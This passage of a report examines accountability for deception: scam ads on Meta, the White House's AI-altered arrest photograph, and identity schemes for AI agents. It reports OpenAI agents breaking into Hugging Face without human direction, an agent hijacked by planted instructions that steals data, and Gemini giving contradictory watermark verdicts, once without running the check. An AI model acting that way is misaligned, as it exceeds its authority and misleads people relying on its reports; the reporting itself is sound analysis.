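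Horwitz ran into the same border when he bought test ads in November 2025. They asked viewers whether they wanted a 10% return every week. Taiwan and Singapore were off limits to him, but in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil the ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of inquiries. (He told everyone who replied that he was a reporter.)

Scammers can also switch from ads to unpaid posts and messages, which advertiser verification doesn't cover. Meta's staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day in messages, marketplace listings and posts, compared with the 15 billion paid ones. In Taiwan, according to Kocpc, criminals in 2026 lured shoppers with posts on Threads, another Meta platform, that offered cheap farm produce and fan merchandise. It is unclear whether the law pushed these scammers from ads to posts, since unpaid scams were common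 long before it.

### Rented accounts and front companies

Horwitz placed his ads without Meta learning who he was. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which buy ads for their clients. These agencies let smaller ones use their accounts, and some of the smaller ones rent them to anyone. Horwitz gave three resellers his real name and told them that he wanted to run banned cryptocurrency ads. Each gave him access to an account for $30 or less, payable in cryptocurrency. The arrangement resembles the one behind the Biden robocall, in which the phone company knew its customer but not the customer's client.

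When Meta's software flagged an ad from one of the big agencies' accounts, Meta also left the ad up until a human had reviewed it, which could take days. Staff acknowledged in one document that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences.

Vetting the agencies did not solve the problem. In 2024 Meta resumed verifying new Chinese agencies after a freeze. They brought in advertising at a rate of $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of it violated its safety rules. It reimposed the freeze late that year. This is the clearest case in the documents of a business passing a check and continuing the conduct it was meant to prevent, although the figure for violations covers gambling and other banned goods as well as scams.

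Front companies are harder to count. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, and Meta found that more than half of the firm's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Reuters found that the address listed for its headquarters did not exist. Yet the firm appeared in Chinese business records, so it could probably have produced registration papers on request. Meta says it has since cut ties with the firm. Consultants hired by Meta reported that AI tools can generate fake papers for advertisers that have none.

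A stolen account can be persuasive because the identity is real. In October 2024, hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to the recruiter's friends and colleagues. A former army officer who had worked with the recruiter lost C$40,000. These were unpaid posts, but advertisements placed through a hacked account would also carry the owner's verified name.

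Meta has tightened its rules on shared accounts. *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026) prohibits ad buyers from combining several end advertisers in one account unless they meet certain conditions or have Meta's written approval. The rules are difficult to enforce. When Horwitz rented his accounts from foreign resellers, Meta already forbade its Chinese agencies to work with them.

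### Who pays when a victim loses money

The scammer owes the money, but victims usually cannot recover it. Canadian police traced C$65,000 taken from the recruiter's colleagues to bank accounts in Nigeria, where they could not seize it. Whether anyone else must repay the victims depends on the country.

From October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator required banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, with the sender's and recipient's banks sharing the cost. A platform that showed the scam ad owes nothing under this scheme.

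On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It singled out ads with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. Its proposed remedies included advertiser verification, better tools for reporting scams and sharing warning signs with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them. The European Union can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion based on 2024 revenue, but a fine would not repay people who lost their savings.

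Victims in the United States generally have to sue, and federal law gives platforms broad protection from claims over content that other people post. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reported in September that three users who say they lost money to fraudulent crypto schemes had sued Meta over the ads. In Horwitz's experiment, Meta's advertising software offered to improve his ads with AI and proposed lines about a "proven system" for earning a steady weekly income. He declined because Reuters forbids its reporters to make false statements. If he had accepted, it would have been harder to call the ad entirely someone else's content, which raises the question of whether the protection would still apply. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes a model bill that campaigners want states to adopt, which would require identity checks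 before an ad can run.

These rules also affect how hard platforms look for scams. Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months. They estimated that making Meta liable for its users' losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Taiwan secured compliance by threatening a penalty larger than the local profit.

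### How much deception verification removes

The best available estimate is that compulsory verification removes up to about three in ten scam ads in the country that requires it, and a smaller share worldwide because some of the ads move to other countries. Verification probably works by making bans harder to evade. A scammer who could otherwise replace a closed Meta account in minutes needs a new passport or a new company each time.

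The remainder is large partly because verified advertisers also break the rules. Meta's staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If they were comparing totals, verified advertisers produced a third of it, which would have remained even under a perfect ban on unverified advertisers.

Google has gone further than Meta in verifying advertisers. Its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* reports that 98% of the ads Australians saw in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity Google had verified. Google still removed 438.6 million ads in Australia that year for all kinds of violations, and its *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 602 million scam-linked removals worldwide. Google says it stopped over 99% of the bad ads before anyone saw them, so these totals measure attempts more than harm. Many of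 the removed ads may also have come from advertisers it had not verified. But Google evidently still needs to examine the ads as well as verify advertisers.

Verifying advertisers is least effective against those who can provide a real name, whether their own or a rented one. *Grandma got her gun* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2026) described ads on Meta's platforms for fake concealed-carry permits. The ads used AI-generated deception, often targeted older people and veterans, and reached millions. A properly registered company could run the same ads for worthless permits under its own name.

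## The White House's altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, the White House's official X account posted a photograph of a civil rights lawyer under arrest, altered to make her appear to be sobbing as a federal agent led her away. Within hours, the White House confirmed that its account had posted a fake. Investigators took seventeen days to connect Steve Kramer with the Biden robocall, whereas here everyone knew from the start who was behind the post. That knowledge did very little to help the lawyer.

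### Two versions in 33 minutes

The lawyer was Nekima Levy Armstrong, a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. On Sunday 18 January she helped lead a protest inside Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors was a senior official in Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Agents arrested her the following Thursday, and her husband filmed the arrest. Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* describes her objecting in the footage to an agent recording her. The agent assures her that the recording is "not going to be on Twitter", X's old name.

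The San Mateo Daily Journal's *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press fact check, reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest in a post at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression at 10:21, and the White House posted its version at 10:54. Vice President JD Vance reposted the White House's version, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

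In Noem's photograph, Levy Armstrong's mouth is closed and she is wearing bright pink lipstick. In the White House's version, as Harrison Dupré describes it in *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester’s Face So That She’s Sobbing*, her mouth is open, tears run down her cheeks and the lipstick is gone. Large text across the picture calls her a "far left agitator" who orchestrated "church riots". Her lawyers later said the alteration had also darkened her face.

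The post carried no label. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* called the image highly realistic and found no watermark or other sign of editing. Noem's department used the unaltered photograph in a press release, so two parts of the government were circulating conflicting images of the same moment.

When reporters asked about the picture, the White House sent them a post by Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Many of the AI pictures the White House posts are obviously not news, like one President Trump had shared two days earlier of himself holding an American flag in Greenland, but the arrest picture had none of the usual signs of a joke. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, says in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026)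 that calling it a meme looks like an attempt to shield it from criticism. Even Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, told Huamani that people who spend much of their time online would recognise a meme at once, while "your grandparents" might not, because it looks real.

### How people found out

The best evidence of the alteration was Noem's photograph. The Associated Press compared the two images and found the agent's badge in the same position and the same lights shining through a curtain, so they could not have been separate photographs taken moments apart. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present, said she had been calm throughout. The next day she released her husband's video, in which she appears composed. By then the White House had confirmed the alteration to a CNN reporter.

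The New York Times ran the White House image through Resemble.AI, a commercial detector, and concluded that it showed signs of manipulation. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had probably used AI, though it was unclear how.

The Intercept, a news site, tried to identify the tool. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID in images that its AI makes or edits, and invites people to check a picture by uploading it to its chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes what happened when its journalists did so three times on the day of the arrest:

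1. They uploaded the White House image, a cropped copy of it and Noem's photograph. Gemini answered that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story reporting this.
2. A few hours later, after Google said it could not reproduce the result, they asked again. Gemini did not mention SynthID, called the White House image "an authentic photograph" and said that Levy Armstrong looked stoic, which was true only of Noem's version.
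3. Less than an hour after that, Gemini reported that a SynthID analysis showed the image was not made with Google's AI, and added that it could not tell whether someone had used another company's.

Google never explained the discrepancy. Gemini's first and third answers contradict each other about the watermark, so it either reported one that was absent or later missed one that was present. The Intercept could not tell which, because the public cannot easily read the watermark without Google's own tool. The second answer seems to be a different failure, in which Gemini gave an opinion without running the check.

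Later in the year, the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found another fault. When users uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the watermark result for the first file. Google said in July that it had fixed this. The fault does not obviously explain The Intercept's trouble, because repeating the first result would have given the same answer each time.

The watermark is still useful. Snopes fact-checkers used it to expose a fake hospital photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. But SynthID can show only whether Google's AI was involved. A correct negative result would not have ruled out a fake made in any other program, and a hurried reader could easily have taken "not made with Google AI" to mean "real".

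The public could compare the two versions because Noem happened to post the original first. If the White House's version had been the only one published, anyone who doubted it that Thursday would have had only a defence lawyer's word against the government's. A signed record of the photograph's editing history could have exposed the change without the original, but only if the White House had chosen to attach that record.

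### Which AI tools would make the edit

Gizmodo asked several AI chatbots to edit the photograph to show Levy Armstrong crying. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT did so, but Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused. Claude's stated reason was that adding a manipulated emotional expression to a photograph of a real person could misrepresent them. xAI's Grok was down at the time. According to Blavity, The New York Times used Grok and Gemini to produce images nearly identical to the White House's.

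Journalists ran these tests quickly, and a differently worded request might have changed some of the results. The companies have also since replaced many of the models. But two of the four tools that Gizmodo could access made the edit, so one company's refusal would have delayed the White House by about a minute. A competent person with ordinary photo-editing software would have needed only a little longer. A later section discusses whether a toolmaker should be held responsible for such an edit.

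The refusals depended on what the user asked for. Vetting the customer would not have led to a refusal, because the White House would have passed checks on its identity, address and payment history.

### The photograph in court

Levy Armstrong's lawyers soon used the altered photograph in court. She had been released on stricter terms than co-defendants freed a week later, and Kushner asked the court to lift them. Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes the filing, which cites the photograph as part of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith". The filing also relied on her 23 years in Minnesota, her family and businesses there, and her lack of any substantive criminal record.

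Lawyers disagreed about how much the image would help her defence. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer interviewed in The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, would have offered it as evidence of a political prosecution, since the White House controls the attorney general. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, told the same reporters that no judge would dismiss charges or impose a meaningful penalty over it.

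Professional rules also restrict what prosecutors may say before a trial. In *Experts*, Martucci cites the American Bar Association's warning against comments likely to heighten "public condemnation of the accused", and a picture of a sobbing "agitator" fits that description well. But the rule is aimed at prosecutors and the people who work with them, and the White House's press staff can say they are neither.

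So far Kuby's prediction has been more accurate. In June the St Paul city attorney declined to bring state charges, but the federal case grew to 38 defendants, all of whom have pleaded not guilty. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026) reported in early November that the court was hearing more than 60 motions. In one, defendants argue that the acts in the indictment would not amount to the offence even if the government proved them. In another, they argue that the government singled them out. Ken White, a defence lawyer whose social media posts Martucci quoted in January, thought claims of selective prosecution would be harder to prove than a free-speech challenge.

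Levy Armstrong's lawyers also dispute whether the indictment, whose authenticity nobody doubts, is faithful to the evidence. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that prosecutors presented "The time for judgment has come" as a threat by Levy Armstrong. Her lawyers replied in November that the pastor who testified about the remark had remembered different words and had recognised them as a quotation from the Bible.

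### Suing the government for a lie

Kushner called the picture defamation. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Gizmodo that a suit would face several hurdles and that "it's not clear to me that even if she sues, she wins." Levy Armstrong would have to show a false statement of fact, and the government could answer that the picture was parody. She would also have to show damage to her reputation, though many people would think no worse of someone for crying during an arrest. As a probable public figure, she would have to prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This might be the easiest hurdle, since a person who edits tears onto a face knows they are not real.

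The federal government also has a defence that other defendants lack, and it would probably end the case before a court considered any of those issues. People can sue the United States only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over many wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims arising out of libel, slander, misrepresentation and deceit. That exclusion covers almost every legal claim that fits what happened to Levy Armstrong.

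She could try suing the employee who made or posted the image, but under the Westfall Act of 1988, the attorney general can certify that the employee was acting within the scope of the job. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant, and the exclusion for libel defeats the claim. A court can review the certification, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that the employee remains protected even when this leaves the injured person with nobody to sue.

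The writer E. Jean Carroll got past this obstacle when she sued Donald Trump over statements he made about her as president in 2019. The Justice Department first argued that he had been acting within his job, but it dropped the argument in 2023, a reversal that LSU Law's *Breaking news! DOJ won’t consider Trump immune* discusses. A jury later awarded her $83.3 million. Trump was denying that he had sexually assaulted her decades before he took office, whereas a communications employee who posts about a federal arrest on the White House's account is much more clearly doing their job.

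Certainty about the source puts Levy Armstrong at a disadvantage. The couple with the leaking roof could sue the inspection company because its name was on the report, but the White House's name on the picture would let the government claim immunity. A private blogger who had posted the same image would be easier to sue.

The Constitution offers little help either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville gave shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included the photograph of a man who had been arrested but never convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process.

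Congress has also long forbidden agencies to spend public money on unauthorised propaganda. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, treats material as "covert" propaganda when an agency conceals that it is the source. In 2004 it faulted the agency that runs Medicare for television segments that were made to look like independent news and did not tell viewers who had produced them. An agency can avoid a finding of covert propaganda by putting its name on the material, as the White House did with the picture.

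### The note on X

X prohibits manipulated media that is likely to deceive people and cause harm, but the visible correction came from its users, who can propose notes on misleading posts. A note appears once enough people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. TheWrap (2026) reported that the White House's post had received a note reading "Digitally altered image", and a fuller version included the fact that Noem had already posted the unedited photograph.

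The note was a better remedy than the voters in New Hampshire had, because it put the correction directly beneath the false picture. But it appeared after the vice president had shared the picture, and it does not appear on copies that people save and send to friends. The note also depended on Noem's photograph.

### Political deepfakes with a name on them

Three months before the arrest, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a deepfake under its own name. During a government shutdown in October 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us", and explained that his party had prepared for a fight over health care. The committee used AI to generate a video of Schumer grinning as he said this, though he had never said it on camera. A small mark in the corner identified the video as AI-generated. The committee's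 communications director told critics to "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

A few days later Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York who was running for mayor of New York City as an independent, posted an AI-generated advertisement called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani". It showed invented criminals endorsing his opponent, and it too carried an AI disclaimer. Cuomo's campaign quickly deleted it and said a junior employee had posted an unfinished draft by mistake.

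Both campaigns identified themselves and, unlike the White House, disclosed their use of AI. The disclosure was more useful in Cuomo's case, because the main thing viewers needed to know was that the criminals were artificial. A viewer who noticed the mark on the Schumer video could still have believed that he had gloated about the shutdown itself, because the video left out his explanation. Schumer could at least reply to political reporters in Washington the same day, whereas Levy Armstrong was in custody when the White House posted her picture.

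### The free-speech objection and the courts

Several states have tried to ban deceptive deepfakes around elections. Critics object that political speech has always included exaggeration, mockery and outright falsehood, and that a government with the power to punish false speech will use it against opponents. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the case of a man who lied about winning a medal for valour, the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as a category of speech unprotected by the First Amendment. On this view, the usual answer to a lie is for someone else to tell the truth.

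Christopher Kohls, who challenged California's laws in court, had made a parody campaign advertisement in 2024 that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her qualifications as the Democratic candidate for president. One law banned distributing materially deceptive altered content about candidates, with malice, in the months before an election. It allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and in Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of this law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. That month he also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users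 post.

Kohls had less success in Minnesota, where it is a crime to spread certain deepfakes to injure a candidate or influence an election. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino, who now presides over Levy Armstrong's case, refused to suspend the law while the suit went on. She reasoned that Kohls's videos were obvious parody, which the law did not cover, and that a state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long. An appeals court upheld her decision. The state's victory was much narrower than California's defeat because neither court decided whether Minnesota's law was constitutional.

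In the Minnesota case, the state submitted a sworn declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited articles that did not exist, because Hancock had used an AI model in drafting it and had not caught the fabricated citations. Provinzino excluded the declaration. Hancock's identity and credentials were not in doubt, and by every account the mistake was honest.

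Supporters of these laws can reasonably reply that defamation law already punishes some deliberate falsehoods, so the First Amendment cannot forbid every such penalty. A fabricated recording also differs from a false claim, because it looks like the evidence people would use to check one. And a correction may never reach the people who saw the fake. Kohls had marked his video as parody, but Elon Musk, the owner of X, left out that description when he reposted the video to his enormous following. These points support narrow laws against realistic fakes of real people, but they do not justify a labelling rule that destroys a joke. The later section on labelling laws discusses what a smaller label can do.

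None of these laws would have helped Levy Armstrong, because they protect candidates and elections. According to NOTUS, no federal law covered non-consensual altered images in general when the White House posted hers, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 applies only to intimate ones.

The free-speech objection is also much weaker when the speaker is the government. The First Amendment protects people from the state, and it gives the White House press office no right to resist rules that Congress makes for it. Congress could require federal agencies to label any realistic altered images of real people they publish, without limiting anyone's freedom to mock a politician. The obstacle is practical, because the president would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override a veto, and then someone in the executive branch would have to enforce the law against the White House.

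### Whether open attribution is enough

There is a reasonable case for relying on attribution alone. Because the White House posted the picture under its own name, reporters knew whom to ask, got an admission the same day and published the two pictures together. Anyone who disliked the alteration could hold it against the administration at the next election and be more suspicious of its next photograph. No official had to rule on what was true. A ban would have left that decision to prosecutors, who in this case worked for the administration that posted the picture.

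That argument depends on the public finding out that the picture was false, which nobody could learn from the name on the account. The name probably made the picture more believable to some people. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) worried that many would assume the image was accurate because it came from a verified account at the highest level of government. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for the picture, but the browser padlock, which many users misread as a sign of safety, is a discouraging precedent.

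Voters may also not mind. Goldman told Gizmodo that the old assumption that voters punish politicians for publishing false information had "clearly broken down", and he feared that voters might reward it. He may be too pessimistic, but elections are still a poor way to hold politicians accountable for false information. People vote on issues such as prices, wars and immigration, and Levy Armstrong would get no damages even if they voted the way she wanted.

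Attribution lets people suspect a source's other pictures, including the true ones. On the Monday of that week, Trump showed reporters photographs of people ICE had detained. When NOTUS asked about the White House's use of altered images, a spokesperson replied that those photographs "were not digitally altered". That may well be true, but readers have only the White House's word for it.

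## Identifiers for AI agents

The White House posted its altered photograph from a widely recognised account, but an AI agent that emails a stranger or places an order may give no name, or one that any program could copy. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, with no human directing the attack. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attackers may be harder to trace, either because someone has hidden their origin or because nobody controls them.

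Several groups want agents to carry identifiers that lead back to a responsible person or company. Their designs differ mainly in who keeps the name of that person or company and who can ask for it. None of the designs checks whether an agent's messages are true.

### One ID for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. An ID for the whole system would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently. One user may have asked for something harmful, or an attacker may have hijacked only one of the sessions. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

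The ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any useful information that the ID contains or links to. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's published description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and might show it only to the authorities.

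The links between agents are meant for cases like a phone scam. Suppose a user tells an agent to run one, and the agent creates helpers at several AI companies to make the calls. A phone company could demand an ID from each helper before connecting it, and keep the ID with the record of the call. When victims complained, the police could follow the links from the helpers to the first agent, and then use the AI company's logs to find the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably get there already by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. (Investigators found Steve Kramer without them.)

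### The four conditions

According to Chan and colleagues, a recipient can rely on an ID only if four conditions hold. The ID's "author" is whoever created it, usually the company that runs the AI system.

| Condition | Attack it rules out | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one the author created | Tampering: someone alters the ID on the way | An encrypted connection |
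| The claimed author really created it | ID spoofing: someone invents an ID in another's name | A digital signature |
| The ID belongs to the instance presenting it | Instance spoofing: someone attaches a genuine ID to their own agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and particular outputs |
| The recipient trusts the author | None | None proposed |

Chan and colleagues call a system of IDs "verifiable" if it defends against tampering and both kinds of spoofing. They do not address trust in the author, citing limited space and the difficulty of the social questions. They also leave aside whether the attributes are accurate, and point out that an author can make mistakes even when all four conditions hold. They give the example of OpenAI, which as of April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the published description. An ID that linked to that description could have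 passed every check while describing the wrong version.

Engineers can reasonably work on the part of the problem they can solve, but verification would have done little for the couple with the leaking roof, because nobody had tampered with or spoofed anything. The fourth condition would not have protected them either, because it concerns the author of the ID, not the author of the report. If the inspection company rented its agent from a large AI company, the couple could have had good reason to trust that AI company completely and still received invented moisture readings from the inspection company.

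### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield and colleagues published a fuller design in August 2026, after a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. It works as follows:

1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal. The principal must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company.
2. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pseudonymous" means that the identifier does not reveal the principal's name. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot match their records.
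3. The registry also holds an agent profile. It lists the models the agent uses and the tests they have undergone, the principal's identity, what the agent may do and who approved that. It can include other details, such as the agent's purpose.
4. The other party to a transaction decides how much to check. It can ignore identity altogether, confirm that the identifier exists, or ask for particular items in the profile. A bank might ask for proof of authority before it moves a large sum, while a sandwich shop probably wouldn't bother.
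5. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent causes harm, it releases some or all of the data, but only through due process of law.

Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find a car's owner. The design is more private than a licence plate, because a pairwise identifier is different for each party that sees it, while a plate is the same for every camera in a city. The researchers believe the scheme could start with existing and proposed standards, without new laws or a new government body. That would make it easy to start, but a dishonest principal could easily ignore it.

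The same goal has wide support. AI companies, government institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026, and the guidance that followed lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. It calls for unique identifiers and for credentials that expire, cover only a defined task and cannot pass between agents. These should let others verify which agent they are dealing with, attribute its actions afterwards and intervene when it malfunctions. Under the guidance, organisations should also renew an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes, a step that would have caught the outdated GPT-4 description.

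### Two Chinese agencies, each with half the answer

China has built a national system that gives the state the name of an AI agent's operator and withholds it from everyone else. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the organisations that built the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They scheduled its public launch for the third quarter of 2026.

A person first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a facial check. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number instead of the person's name. The person then registers each agent with the Center, which issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on this credential, and the service keeps a record of the proof.

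The ministry therefore knows who the person is but not which agents they run, while the Center can link the agents only to a reference number. To trace an agent to a person, a legal authority must compel the Center to give up the reference number and then compel the ministry to say whose it is. A hacker or corrupt official with access to only one body's records could not make that link, and the companies that deal with the agent never learn the person's name.

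He and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this "split-knowledge" arrangement. The barrier between the two bodies is legal and administrative, not mathematical, and both belong to the same state. A government that can compel both can identify anyone without having to tell them. He and colleagues concede that cryptographic schemes in which several key-holders must cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better. They chose the weaker arrangement because the ministry's identity service already worked that way.

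Both designs hide the principal's name from the other party and reveal it through legal process. The choice between them depends on whom the principal has more reason to fear. A Chinese user who mainly worries about platforms collecting personal data gains a good deal from the state scheme, but a dissident gains very little.

### Selling a van with a bad gearbox

A hypothetical sale shows what these systems check and when. A man wants to sell a van with a failing gearbox. He registers an agent under the design of Hadfield and colleagues, and tells it to advertise the van as freshly serviced and to fake a garage invoice with photographs of new parts. A woman's agent finds the advertisement and looks up the seller's agent in the registry, which confirms that it is registered and authorized to sell the van. She pays $9,000, and the gearbox fails a week later.

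| Stage | What the system establishes | Who checks the agent's messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A real person stands behind the agent | Nobody: it has sent none yet |
| Sale | The agent is registered and may sell the van | Nobody |
| Complaint | The identifier belongs to a registered agent | The buyer, by driving the van |
| Tracing | The seller's name, after a court order | Nobody, until a court hears the buyer's claim |

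No official body examines the invoice until it reaches court, long after the buyer has paid. The garage named on the invoice could have exposed it in a two-minute phone call before the sale, but the identity system doesn't include that check.

The Chinese scheme would reach the same result through the service's records, which would show that this agent had made contact. But whether the agent also signs the content of its messages is a "deployment detail" that He and colleagues have left for a later version of their paper. This detail matters a great deal to the seller, who without a signature on the invoice could admit that his agent contacted the buyer but deny that it sent that particular file. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes closing this gap by binding an agent's identity to its content.

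Due process also costs money, so a buyer who has lost $9,000 may think a court order worth the trouble, but someone who paid $40 for a fake concert ticket will not. He and colleagues accept that victims cannot find out themselves who is behind an agent. They defend this as necessary for privacy, because any tool that let victims identify a principal would also help prying service operators and apps that pool their records to do the same. That concern is reasonable, but a swindler who keeps each theft small could stay anonymous indefinitely under either design unless the authorities connect the complaints.

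### What the agent may do

An agent also needs authority from its user, and many agents now get it by logging in as that user. The service's records then look the same whether the user or the agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends replacing this practice with an "on-behalf-of" token, a digital credential that names both the user who gave permission and the agent that received it.

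Agents also pass work to other agents, and each should receive less authority than the one before. An agent with $2,000 to spend on a holiday might authorise a second agent only to book one hotel room for up to $150. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down such a chain.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar permissions to payments. A user signs an "intent mandate" that records an instruction, such as to find a waterproof jacket for under $100. A "cart mandate" then approves a particular purchase. The user normally signs this too, but the agent can issue it alone if the user approved this in advance and the purchase meets every condition in the instruction.

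Some companies also offer "know your agent" checks, which extend banks' know-your-customer checks to software. One protocol, KYAPay, combines verified identity details and payment information in a single token, so an agent can buy from a shop where its user has no account. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a check at registration cannot show how the agent will behave later under different instructions. The check also places no limits on any other agent to which the registered agent hands work.

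Accurate records of authority can still fail to settle a dispute. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the AI company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. None of these records connects the charge to the instruction. The shop accepted a general permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier, and never saw the later instruction.

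Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company involved would record. The AI company would sign the user's limits, and the shop would check them before taking payment. AP2 provides some of this evidence but does not determine who bears the loss.

These measures mainly protect principals from their own agents, and they look worth having. They would give the van's buyer excellent evidence that she agreed to pay $9,000 and that the seller's agent had authority to take it, but neither she nor the seller disputes those facts.

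### An obedient agent and a reliable one

Proof that an agent has permission to act cannot show why it acts. Otsuka and colleagues call this the "semantic intent gap". In their example, an attacker takes over an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Secure hardware correctly confirms that nobody has modified the agent's program, and a cryptographic proof correctly shows that the agent may open a database. The agent then steals the data. *Binding Agent ID* would tie a verified person to the exact program that runs (see the section on signed records), but the hijacked agent would pass that check because it is running the right program.

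Otsuka and colleagues ask whether cryptography can ever prove intent. They describe a gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does. Even a perfect proof of intent would not have helped the van's buyer, because it would only have shown that the agent was doing what the seller wanted, which was to commit fraud.

The financial industry is working on evidence of an agent's reliability. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from identity and defines it as assurance that an agent will stay within stated limits. It proposes a profile that records what an agent may do, how much it does without approval, which controls contain it and what evidence supports these claims. A bank can write the profile itself, test the agent in its own systems, or have an independent assessor run the tests. The agent's credential can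 then point to the profile, so another company can see who is calling and how well the agent has performed.

One of their examples does test the content of an agent's work. The agent reviews alerts about suspicious transactions and drafts a report for a human analyst. If it invents facts in a test draft, it cannot get a profile, however high its average score. The profile lasts a month at most, and a material change to the model or its tools ends it sooner.

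This would help with honest mistakes, because a bank does not want its agent inventing evidence, but it would help much less against a bank or van seller that does want that. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the first two levels of assurance are self-assessment and that companies have an incentive to rate themselves too favorably. A dishonest operator could also pass an independent test and change the agent's instructions the next day. That ought to void the profile, but only if someone notices. The profile also describes how an agent performed on test cases, so a buyer would still need other evidence for her particular invoice.

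### The risk of surveillance

Identifiers could make agents easy to track. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to that of cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people across websites. Companies might also add more information about users to the identifiers to predict fraud, and then refuse service to people who merely resemble fraudsters.

Pairwise identifiers partly answer this objection because they make records harder to combine. The Chinese system uses them for people but gives each agent one public address for all services, so services can pool what they know about an agent, though not its owner's name. The State Information Center can also see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person. An agent's work may also let others guess its owner without a registry, for example if it books dental appointments for one family.

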